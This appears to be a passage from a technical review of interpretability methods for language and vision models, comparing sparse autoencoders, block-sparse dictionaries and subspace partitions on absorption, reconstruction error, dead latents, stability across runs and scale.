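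Individual latents can still be easy to interpret. For temperature, Goodfire shows one latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and another for extreme heat. Among the latents for calendar years, some fire on a particular final digit and others carry information about the decade. A year is then a combination of a digit and a decade, so "one latent per value" is too simple a description of this part of the dictionary. That description would fit better if the final digit and the decade were treated as separate variables.

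### Grouping latents that fire together

Cosine similarity can miss latents for distant parts of a ring, so researchers have also grouped latents by which ones fire together. In 2024, Matthew Clarke and colleagues reported that such groups can map out interpretable subspaces.

Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity between latents in the Llama SAEs. They used labels to choose three latents each for colours, days and temperature, then checked whether each measure separated the nine latents into the right three groups. The two measures that worked best were the probability that one latent fires given that another does and the couplings from an Ising model, which they had also used on synthetic shapes. Cosine similarity between decoder directions and correlation between activation values both failed.

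The test covered only nine latents, but the result suggests that a different grouping might have improved the SAE partition's score of 0.56 in Huang and Hahn's patching tests.

Bhalla and colleagues then applied the Ising method, without labels, to a BatchTopK SAE with 64 active latents. It recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one they had not known about, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They judged the groups by their shapes and did not report what share of all groups was meaningful. They call the method unreliable because some latents respond to several concepts, which makes the pattern of joint firing less clear.

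In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tried to group the latents of vision-model SAEs using correlations and Ising-style couplings, "without great success". Goodfire doubts that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach, and has turned to dictionaries that contain subspaces from the start.

### Group gating and the rank penalty

Dalili and Mahdavi call their block-sparse dictionary a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA). Its latents come in K groups of r. For each group k, the encoder computes a list of r numbers, $p_k = E_k h$, and the dictionary keeps the s groups whose lists have the greatest length. If T is the set of groups it keeps, the reconstruction is

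$$\hat{h} = \sum_{k \in T} D_k\,p_k, \qquad |T| = s,$$

where the columns of $D_k$ are the group's decoder directions. All r numbers in an active group count, including negative ones. Moving from one point to another within a group's subspace therefore costs nothing extra, and the sparsity rule gives no reason to add a latent halfway between two others.

However, a group of six directions may be too large for its feature. The training loss therefore includes the penalty

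$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_{*},$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{*}$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The matrix $D_kE_k$ turns an activation into the group's contribution to the reconstruction, and the number of its non-zero singular values is the number of dimensions the group uses. Just as an L1 penalty removes small coefficients, this penalty removes weak dimensions.

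On synthetic data, the penalty lowered the effective dimension of groups for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, while groups for eight-dimensional features still had 7.9 effective dimensions. The penalty can therefore separate small features from large ones, but a group's measured dimension can still be several times that of its feature.

Dalili and Mahdavi also prove that one group recovers the whole subspace of a feature at every global minimum of the loss. The proof assumes that activations come from a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, only one group may be active, the group is large enough, and the penalty is not too strong. They leave to future work the harder case, in which the encoder has to choose the right groups from a sum of several features.

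### Absorption and concept members in GPT-2

The main comparison uses layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and three kinds of SAE: top-k, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Every dictionary has 24,576 decoder directions and was trained on 300 million tokens. SASA arranges its directions in 4,096 groups of six and activates 20 groups per token, which gives 120 active numbers, the same as the SAEs' target.

| Measure | SASA | Best of the three SAEs |
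|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption (full) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Concept-family absorption (mean) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Prediction of concept members | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Automated interpretability | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Cross-entropy score | 98.7% | 99.7% |

Lower is better in the first two rows, and higher is better in the others. The figures are averages over three training runs.

The first-letter test looks for absorption in latents for a word's first letter, such as an S latent that fails to fire on "snake". Full absorption is the share of cases where all the main latents for a letter are too weak and another latent carries a substantial part of the letter's representation.

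SASA's lead here comes partly from how it works. The test scores the six numbers in a group separately. In an SAE, each latent can switch off independently, but in an active SASA group all six numbers are normally nonzero. A number in the group can still be too small or have the wrong sign, but it is less likely to be zero than an SAE latent is.

The second test covers ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours, and scores a whole SASA group against single SAE latents. An SAE with a separate latent for each country would score badly, even though those latents might be what a researcher wants. The result shows that SASA keeps more of a family in one unit, but it doesn't show that this is the right unit for every purpose. The result also depends heavily on group size. With two directions per group instead of six, family absorption rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the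 best SAE's rate, while mean first-letter absorption rose only from 11.3% to 13.9%.

The prediction test is the most useful of the three for deciding whether a subspace acts as a variable. Dalili and Mahdavi choose the SASA group that best detects a family, such as weekdays, and train a linear classifier to identify the weekday from the group's six numbers. For an SAE, they use up to six latents, also chosen for detecting the family as a whole. Both classifiers can therefore use six numbers, but the selection favours SASA, because the latents that best detect weekdays in general may be poor at distinguishing Monday from Tuesday, and six others might do better. The 17-point gap still shows that a single group often encodes which member is present as well as the family.

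Despite these gains, SASA reconstructs activations less accurately than the SAEs. The cross-entropy score measures how well GPT-2 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activation, on a scale from 0% (activation set to zero) to 100% (original activation). SASA loses 1.3 points, three to four times as much as the top-k SAE (0.4) and the BatchTopK SAE (0.3), though all the losses are small. Unlike the SAEs, SASA was trained with normalised inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start, which could have affected any of the results.

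SASA also does slightly worse on automated interpretability. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a single description fits a group less well when it combines several related values. One of their GPT-2 groups responds to days, months, years and seasons, and each occupies a different region of the group's six-dimensional space. "Time expressions" would be a fair label, but the group combines several variables that a researcher might want to change separately.

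### Months in Mistral-7B

At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi selected the units that respond to the names of months. They found 77 latents in the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained, and 8 groups in their own dictionary. Each group has eight decoder directions, so the reduction is from 77 to 8 when counted in units but only from 77 to 64 when counted in directions.

The SAE also has 65,536 latents, twice as many as the 32,768 directions in SASA. The month units therefore make up about 0.12% of the SAE and 0.20% of SASA. SASA saves a reader from assembling dozens of latents, but it doesn't use a smaller share of its dictionary.

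Its advantage is clearer in how it organises the months. The two strongest groups account for 67% of the combined size of the selected groups' outputs on month names, while the twelve strongest latents account for 28% of the SAE's activation. In the strongest group alone, the average positions of the twelve months form a complete ring in calendar order. That group responds to every month, so a researcher doesn't have to find latents for missing months.

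Dalili and Mahdavi also tested whether the groups affect the model's predictions. In prompts where the next word should be a month, removing the component in the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1% to 40.9%. In prompts where the next word should not be a month, adding a vector from the group raised this probability from 5.6% to 34.6%, and to 78.7% at twice the strength. The results for weekdays were similar. Steering with vectors from other groups, or with random vectors of the same length, had much smaller effects.

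These results show that the group influences whether the model writes a month, but not that it determines *which* month. Evidence for that comes from Dalili and Mahdavi, who moved activations around the rings for months and days and found that the model's calendar predictions changed. The 40.9% that remained after removal suggests that some of the model's information about months lies outside this group, which is consistent with the seven other groups that respond to months.

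SASA's advantage on absorption was larger in Mistral than in GPT-2. In Mistral, its mean first-letter absorption score was 25.9%, compared with 66.1% for the SAE. But the two Mistral dictionaries differ in width and amount of training, so the GPT-2 comparison is more reliable.

Dalili and Mahdavi's measurements suggest that splitting is often milder than the months example implies. They grouped the SAE directions by similarity and, for each cluster of more than three latents, divided the number of latents by the number of principal components needed to explain 80% of the cluster's variance. The median ratio was 1.67 in Mistral and 2.18 in GPT-2, or about two latents for every dimension. Grouping by similarity may miss latents that point in very different directions, so the true ratio could be higher.

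Severe splitting is possible when few latents can be active. In a synthetic test with a 16-dimensional feature, lowering the number of active latents from 64 to 32 raised the number that contributed most of the reconstruction from about 32 to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, the number of main contributors stayed near 8. These were top-k SAEs, so splitting doesn't require an L1 penalty.

### Block-sparse featurizers in vision models

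Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, developed three dictionaries, which they call block-sparse featurizers. The first keeps the k blocks with the largest outputs and learns the encoder and decoder without further constraints. The second also keeps k blocks, but makes the directions in each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. The third shortens every block's output by a fixed amount and drops any block whose output was shorter than that amount. In all three, whether a block switches on depends only on the length of its output, so rotating the axes inside the block doesn't affect whether it switches on.

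Fel and colleagues tested the dictionaries on synthetic activations made by summing lines and curved shapes. They matched each shape with the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the shape's variance that block reconstructed. The three featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97, out of a possible 0.99, and a top-k SAE scored about 0.53.

MFA scored only 0.38 because it treats an activation as coming from one region and cannot represent the sum of several shapes. When Fel and colleagues added the contributions of its subspaces instead of averaging them, the score rose to 0.88. MFA had therefore found much of the right geometry, but averaging the contributions did not suit these data.

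All the experiments on trained networks in *Structuring Sparsity* use vision models. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, researchers had previously found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers every orientation. Three pairs of its 16 available dimensions contained 89% of its variance. They also trained featurizers on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, and found blocks for lighting and shadow.

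To compare dictionaries of different shapes, they estimated how many bits are needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. For a dictionary with G blocks, k of them active, this is

$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L_{\text{code}} + L_{\text{residual}} + \frac{1}{N}L_{\text{dictionary}}.$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to list the active blocks. The other terms are the bits needed to encode the numbers inside those blocks, the remaining error, and the dictionary, whose bits are divided among N activations. In DINOv3, featurizers needed fewer bits than SAEs, and the best block size was two to four dimensions. Even when blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they effectively used about three on average.

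The first term also favors SASA in the GPT-2 comparison. Listing SASA's 20 active groups out of 4,096 takes about 179 bits, while listing 120 active latents out of 24,576 takes about 1,089. SASA's reconstruction is somewhat worse, but it has far less freedom in choosing what to combine. A full comparison would also need the other three terms, and SASA's larger error would offset some of this advantage.

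Three dimensions per concept may not be typical of language. Fel and colleagues suggest the number reflects the spatial nature of vision. In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi needed 14 principal components to explain 90% of the variance in prompts containing time expressions, and 33 for prompts containing place names. Such prompts vary in more than one feature, so these counts don't measure the size of a single concept. But if typical language features were as small as the vision blocks, a 32-dimensional subspace, one of the smallest NDM finds in GPT-2, could hold about ten of them.

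### Blocks can split features too

Jerpelea and Ananthram tested the second kind of featurizer independently in August 2026. Their synthetic data have 64 lines and 64 curved shapes in 128 dimensions, with four features in each activation. The featurizer has 256 three-dimensional blocks, of which four are active. They scored how well the best matching unit reconstructs each feature, where 1 is perfect:

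| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, latents grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping the latents after training closes most of the gap when features are independent, and somewhat less of it when they are correlated. Much of an SAE's apparent failure on curved features therefore comes from scoring latents individually.

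The featurizer's score is well below the 0.93 to 0.97 that Fel and colleagues report, although Jerpelea and Ananthram matched its block size and sparsity to the data. Some features split over two blocks, usually with nearly perpendicular subspaces. Features split even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and every feature split when the featurizer activated eight blocks instead of four. Which features split varied between training runs, and every feature had a single block in at least one of ten runs, so the data do not make splitting unavoidable. Jerpelea and Ananthram are unsure what causes it.

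They reduced the problem by making overlapping blocks compete. If two blocks cover similar directions, only the one with the larger output may be active on a given input, and a block that repeatedly has the larger output eventually takes over the feature. On the correlated data, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. Another problem remains unsolved, which is that a three-dimensional block sometimes combined up to three unrelated lines. Training with a mixture of block sizes failed in all four versions they tried.

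Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained featurizers on two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP. They found that most features were spread over several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see an effect. They give few details of these experiments and did not test a language model, but the finding resembles the eight month groups in Mistral. NDM's merging step might help with this problem, since it joins subspaces that share a lot of information, as two halves of one curved shape often would.

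### Does an SAE direction lie inside one NDM subspace?

If latents are values of NDM's variables, each latent's decoder direction should lie almost entirely in one subspace of the partition. For a direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ of length 1, the share in subspace s is

$$\rho_{js} = \lVert P_s\,\mathbf{d}_j \rVert^2, \qquad \sum_{s=1}^{S}\rho_{js} = 1.$$

The shares add up to 1 because the subspaces are orthogonal and together span the whole space. A latent for "previous token is John" should have a share near 1 in the previous-token subspace and near 0 in the others. A latent for "York" after "New" might have half its squared length in the previous-token subspace and half in one for the current token. It could be perfectly interpretable, but it would represent a combination of two variables.

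A random direction has an average share of $d_s/d$. For a 64-dimensional subspace of GPT-2 Small, this is 64/768, or 8.3%, and random directions typically differ from this average by about 1.4 percentage points. A share of 30% would be far above chance but would still leave most of the latent outside the subspace.

Reporting only each latent's *largest* share raises the chance level. After the fifth layer, NDM's partition has two subspaces of 128 dimensions each, so a random direction has a largest share of about 18%. One can instead compute the effective number of subspaces a latent occupies, $1/\sum_s \rho_{js}^2$. This is 1 for a latent inside one subspace, 2 for one divided equally between two, and about 8.6 for a random direction in this partition.

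Random directions are also too easy a baseline. SAE directions tend to follow the directions in which activations vary most, so many could have a large share in a high-variance subspace for that reason alone. A better control would keep the SAE and the block sizes but replace NDM's rotation with a PCA rotation or a random one. It would also leave out latents that never fire and weight the rest by how much they contribute, because a dictionary can contain thousands of latents with little effect on any reconstruction.

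None of the experiments on trained dictionaries measures these shares for NDM's subspaces. Fel and colleagues come closest. They picture six blocks in DINOv3 and mark the SAE direction nearest to each block's subspace. In each picture, that direction follows one axis of a concept that varies along several. But DINOv3 is a vision model, the subspaces are of a different kind from NDM's, and six selected matches cannot show how most latents would score.

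The results on absorption give some reason to expect mixed shares in GPT-2, because properties that share a latent, such as a letter and a particular word, may belong to different NDM variables. Latents for common, general properties might then lie mostly in one subspace, while latents for specific phrases are spread across several. The measurement needs only NDM's rotation and a trained SAE for the same layer, so it would take little computing time.

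## How much of the activation each method accounts for

Coverage can mean how much of the activation vector a method rebuilds, how much of it people can interpret, or how many of the model's concepts have their own unit. A method that does well in one sense may do poorly in the others. A partition into subspaces rebuilds every activation exactly, but so does a random rotation. It also has no separate unit for one city or one chemical element. A large SAE may have a latent for each, but it loses part of the activation.

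### The unread part of GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation for four of the thirteen subspaces after the tenth layer. Each of these four has 32 dimensions, so together they make up 128 of the 768 dimensions, or 17%. They account for a much larger share of the variance, about 9,500 (400 + 4,000 + 4,800 + 300) of the 22,100 total across all thirteen subspaces, or 43%.

A few tokens can produce a variance this large, so nearly half of the activation isn't necessarily unexplained. The subspace with a variance of 4,000 behaves much like an unread one after the fifth layer, in which nearly all the activations point the same way. In that earlier subspace, the activations in Huang and Hahn's examples have lengths of 10 to 50, but the end-of-text token has a length of about 2,000. If one token in a thousand had a length of 2,000 and all the others were close to zero, the variance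 would be about 0.001 × 2,000², or 4,000, so a single kind of token could account for all the variance of such a subspace.

Outliers of this kind also affected measurements by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) in *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces*. The researchers excluded any activation whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean, because a few extreme activations can inflate the variance in some directions. Applying the same filter to GPT-2 would show how much of the 43% comes from ordinary text.

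In the patching test on years, the four unread subspaces together accounted for only 8% of the summed effect (3.4 of 45.0 percentage points). This is reassuring, but the test covers only one task, and a similar subspace one layer earlier had the largest effect in another test.

Variance is a poor guide to importance. In Huang and Hahn's raw data for one of their PCA baselines, after the seventh layer, the 32 directions with the most variance account for 78% of the total variance but only 4% of the summed effect when the position of the repeated name changes. The 192 directions with the least variance account for 2% of the variance and 28% of the effect. A dictionary could therefore explain 98% of the variance at this layer and still miss much of what the model uses for this task.

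Low-variance directions also matter on general text. Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-variance directions of an activation in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of the model's performance this recovered, relative to setting the activation to zero. In the residual stream, they had to keep 96.9% of the directions, or about 3,970 of 4,096, to recover 99% of the performance.

After the tenth layer, 83% of dimensions have an interpretation. This figure is not comparable with Shafran and colleagues' interpretability scores for MFA and SAEs, because a subspace counts as interpreted even if its label is as general as "local context".

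### Variables smaller than a block

The 83% is an upper limit, because a correct interpretation of a block can leave out a small variable, such as sentiment, that shares the block with something else.

Suppose sentiment takes up one coordinate of a 32-dimensional block, and all 32 coordinates are equal in magnitude. Two activations that differ only in the sign of the sentiment coordinate have a cosine similarity of 30/32, or 0.94. This is well above the usual preimage threshold of 0.85, so cheerful and gloomy texts would appear in the same preimage, and a reader would have no reason to mention sentiment. Changing the sign of two coordinates still gives 0.875. In the 64-dimensional blocks from which NDM starts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, four coordinates could change sign and the text would stay in the preimage.

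A variable with unusually large values would be easier to notice. But both the reading and the patching tests could miss most small variables, since swapping the block would also change 31 other coordinates. An SAE has no such minimum size, and one or two latents can represent sentiment without involving anything else.

### What reconstructions leave out

SAEs and MFA reconstruct activations only approximately. Shafran and colleagues compared their mean squared error per coordinate on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. As a simple baseline, they replaced each activation with the nearest of 32,000 K-means centres.

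| Model and layer | SAE | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 8,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions | K-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The errors are comparable only within a row, because activations differ in size between layers and models. MFA has a lower error than the SAE in four of the twelve comparisons, although Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs have the lower error in every setting. Three of those four are at layer 8 of Llama, where the SAE's error is also far higher than that of K-means. A dictionary with tens of thousands of directions should have a lower error than a list of cluster centres, so there may be a problem with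 this SAE or with how it was applied.

At the other three layers, the SAE's advantage shrinks as MFA gets more regions. With 32,000 regions, MFA's error is 35% higher than the SAE's at layer 6 of Gemma, 18% higher at layer 22 of Llama and 3% lower at layer 18 of Gemma. These results are good given that MFA usually describes an activation with one region and ten numbers.

Squared error doesn't measure how much the part of the activation missing from the reconstruction matters to the model. The cross-entropy score measures this more directly, by testing how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation. The best SAEs for GPT-2 lose less than half a point on this score.

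But such shortfalls are larger than they look, because a score of 0% corresponds to setting the whole activation to zero. If that raises the prediction loss from 3 to 11 nats per token, a reconstruction that scores 99% adds 0.08 nats, which makes the correct next token about 8% less probable on average (geometric mean). A more intuitive measure is the compute needed to train a model with the same loss. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that inserting the reconstructions of a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

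In 2024, Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark studied the part of the activation that SAEs miss, which they called the "dark matter" of SAEs. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. Larger SAEs mostly reconstructed the same contexts poorly as smaller ones did. The part of the error that no linear function could predict seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, so it may not be just a collection of rare features that a wider dictionary would gradually recover.

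Curved features could contribute to this nonlinear error. If a few latents cover a circle, the error depends on where an activation falls between them, which is not a linear function of the activation. However, Dalili and Mahdavi's block-sparse dictionary, which was designed for such features, reconstructs activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs. So far there is little evidence that using subspaces as units removes the error in language models.

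In 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits through sparse features and included "error nodes" for whatever their dictionaries failed to reconstruct. A partition into subspaces needs no error nodes because it reconstructs the activation exactly. Huang and Hahn point out that building circuits from sparse features usually means replacing parts of the model with approximations, while a circuit built from subspaces could use the model's own activations and weights. This is an advantage only if the subspaces can be usefully interpreted.

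### Unused latents

Larger SAEs tend to have more dead latents, which never fire in a long sample of text. In Templeton and colleagues' three SAEs, the share of latents that never fired over 10 million tokens rose with size from 2% to 35% and then to 65%. The number of live latents still grew, from about 1 million to 2.7 million and then to 12 million, but the largest SAE had only about four times as many live latents as the middle one, with eight times as many latents in total.

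Some of the latents counted as dead may just fire rarely. If a latent fires on average once every 10 million tokens, and its firings are independent, it has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary meant for very rare concepts needs to be tested on many more tokens.

Wang and colleagues have since found one cause of dead latents and a remedy. They studied the outputs of attention layers, where about 60% of the directions account for 99% of the variance. An SAE usually starts with random directions, so many of its latents initially point partly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. Wang and colleagues instead started all the latents inside the subspace with the most variance, and used an optimiser designed for sparse updates. Together, these changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with a million latents on Llama-3.1-8B.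 At this size, the new starting directions alone still left many latents dead.

The remedy probably helps less in the residual stream, where capturing 99% of the variance requires more than 90% of the directions. In a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, dead latents were most common at the attention outputs and the last two layers' MLP outputs, where activations are concentrated in the fewest dimensions. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, so something other than low dimensionality may have caused most of their dead latents.

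### Concepts without a latent

A dictionary with few dead latents can still lack a latent for a particular concept. To check for this, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase that mentions the concept and took the five most active latents at the phrase's last token. The model wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all of London's boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Whether a concept gets a latent depends mainly on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues examined chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. A concept had an even chance of a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary,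 that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents for an even chance of a latent.

A reconstruction can preserve a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The dictionary would then represent the concept, but researchers would have no single latent to label or change.

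NDM doesn't need one latent per concept, since a subspace can represent any number of values. But a researcher who reads a subspace through its preimages can still miss rare concepts. Huang and Hahn's collection has about 1.18 million activations per layer, so a concept that occurs less than once in 118,000 tokens will usually appear fewer than ten times. Finding ten examples of a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would take about 120 million activations, or about 370 gigabytes for one layer of GPT-2 Small at four bytes per number.

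That is feasible for one layer, and a researcher who already has a concept in mind can add texts about it. Finding rare concepts that nobody thought to look for is much harder. An SAE is better for this because it has already been trained on a very large amount of text, and its features provide a list of candidate concepts.

### Whether a second run finds the same units

If the units reflect the model and not the training run, a second run should produce the same ones. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For a dictionary with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer in Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the latents appeared in both runs. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than top-k SAEs, even at the same sparsity.

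This result counts against treating each latent as one of the model's own features. Its implications for subspaces are less clear, because two runs could divide the same subspace into different directions, which would look like disagreement when latents are compared one at a time. Comparing the spans of matching groups of latents would distinguish this case from one in which the two SAEs captured different information.

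The latents an SAE learns also depend on the size of its dictionary. In Templeton and colleagues' SAEs, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger dictionaries have a group of latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues examined such differences by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so they contained information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others were mainly finer versions of latents the smaller SAE already had. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it broke a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that SAEs do not find a unique and complete set of basic units.

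There is no comparable evidence for NDM, because Huang and Hahn report no repeated runs that change only the seed. Their rotation for GPT-2 always starts from the identity matrix, so repeated runs might agree partly because they start in the same place. A fair test would also use random starting rotations.

Some of their other results suggest that the starting point matters. In their top-down variant, which first divides the space in two, blocks of 25 and 75 dimensions gave quite different results from blocks of 75 and 25. These are the same problem with the blocks in a different order, so they have the same best possible solution, and training must have stopped at different partitions.

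The settings also have a large effect on the number of subspaces. Across the 24 combinations that Huang and Hahn tried, it ranged from 5 to 19 after the tenth layer. With the largest search size and a merging threshold of 0.02, waiting 8,000 steps between mergers instead of 4,000 raised the number at all four layers, from 5 or 6 to 9. Merging too early presumably joins blocks that further training would have made independent.

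After the tenth layer, one trial of the top-down variant of NDM found 12 subspaces with between 12 and 162 dimensions. In the patching test on years, one had an effect of 40.7 percentage points, and no other had more than 2.8. Both versions of NDM therefore concentrate the year in a single subspace, but that subspace has 162 dimensions in one and 64 in the other. Huang and Hahn don't report how much the two subspaces overlap.

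Shafran and colleagues compared three ways of choosing MFA's starting centres by measuring training time, fit and the spacing of the final centres. They did not measure whether the same regions recurred, so that question is open for MFA too. One could answer it for NDM on GPT-2 with little compute by matching the subspaces of two runs and measuring their overlap.

### Models and layers covered

Researchers have applied SAEs to much larger models than they have either subspace method. These include Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1, a 671-billion-parameter model for which Goodfire published SAEs in 2025. Public collections cover every layer of some smaller models, including Llama-3.1-8B, so researchers can often use an existing SAE instead of training one.

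Huang and Hahn applied NDM at four places in GPT-2 Small and one each in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. In the two larger models, they applied it in the middle of a layer, after attention adds its output and before the MLP does. With partitions at only six places, nobody can yet trace a variable from layer to layer through a whole model, although Huang and Hahn see such circuits as the main use of their subspaces.

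MFA's large mixtures cover four layers in two models. Shafran and colleagues also trained small mixtures at every layer of both models for the causal benchmark, but these describe only the benchmark's data.

Compute time does not explain why NDM has been used only on small models. Each training step rotates all the activations being searched, and the computation per activation grows with the square of the number of dimensions. Qwen2.5-1.5B has twice as many dimensions as GPT-2 Small, and training took four times as long for about the same number of steps, as expected. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions and Qwen has 1,536, so one partition should take about seven times as long as Qwen's 8 hours, or about 57 hours on a single H100.

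That assumes the same search size and number of steps would be enough, and a larger model may well need more of both. Choosing the settings without known circuits to test them on could also take more compute than the training.
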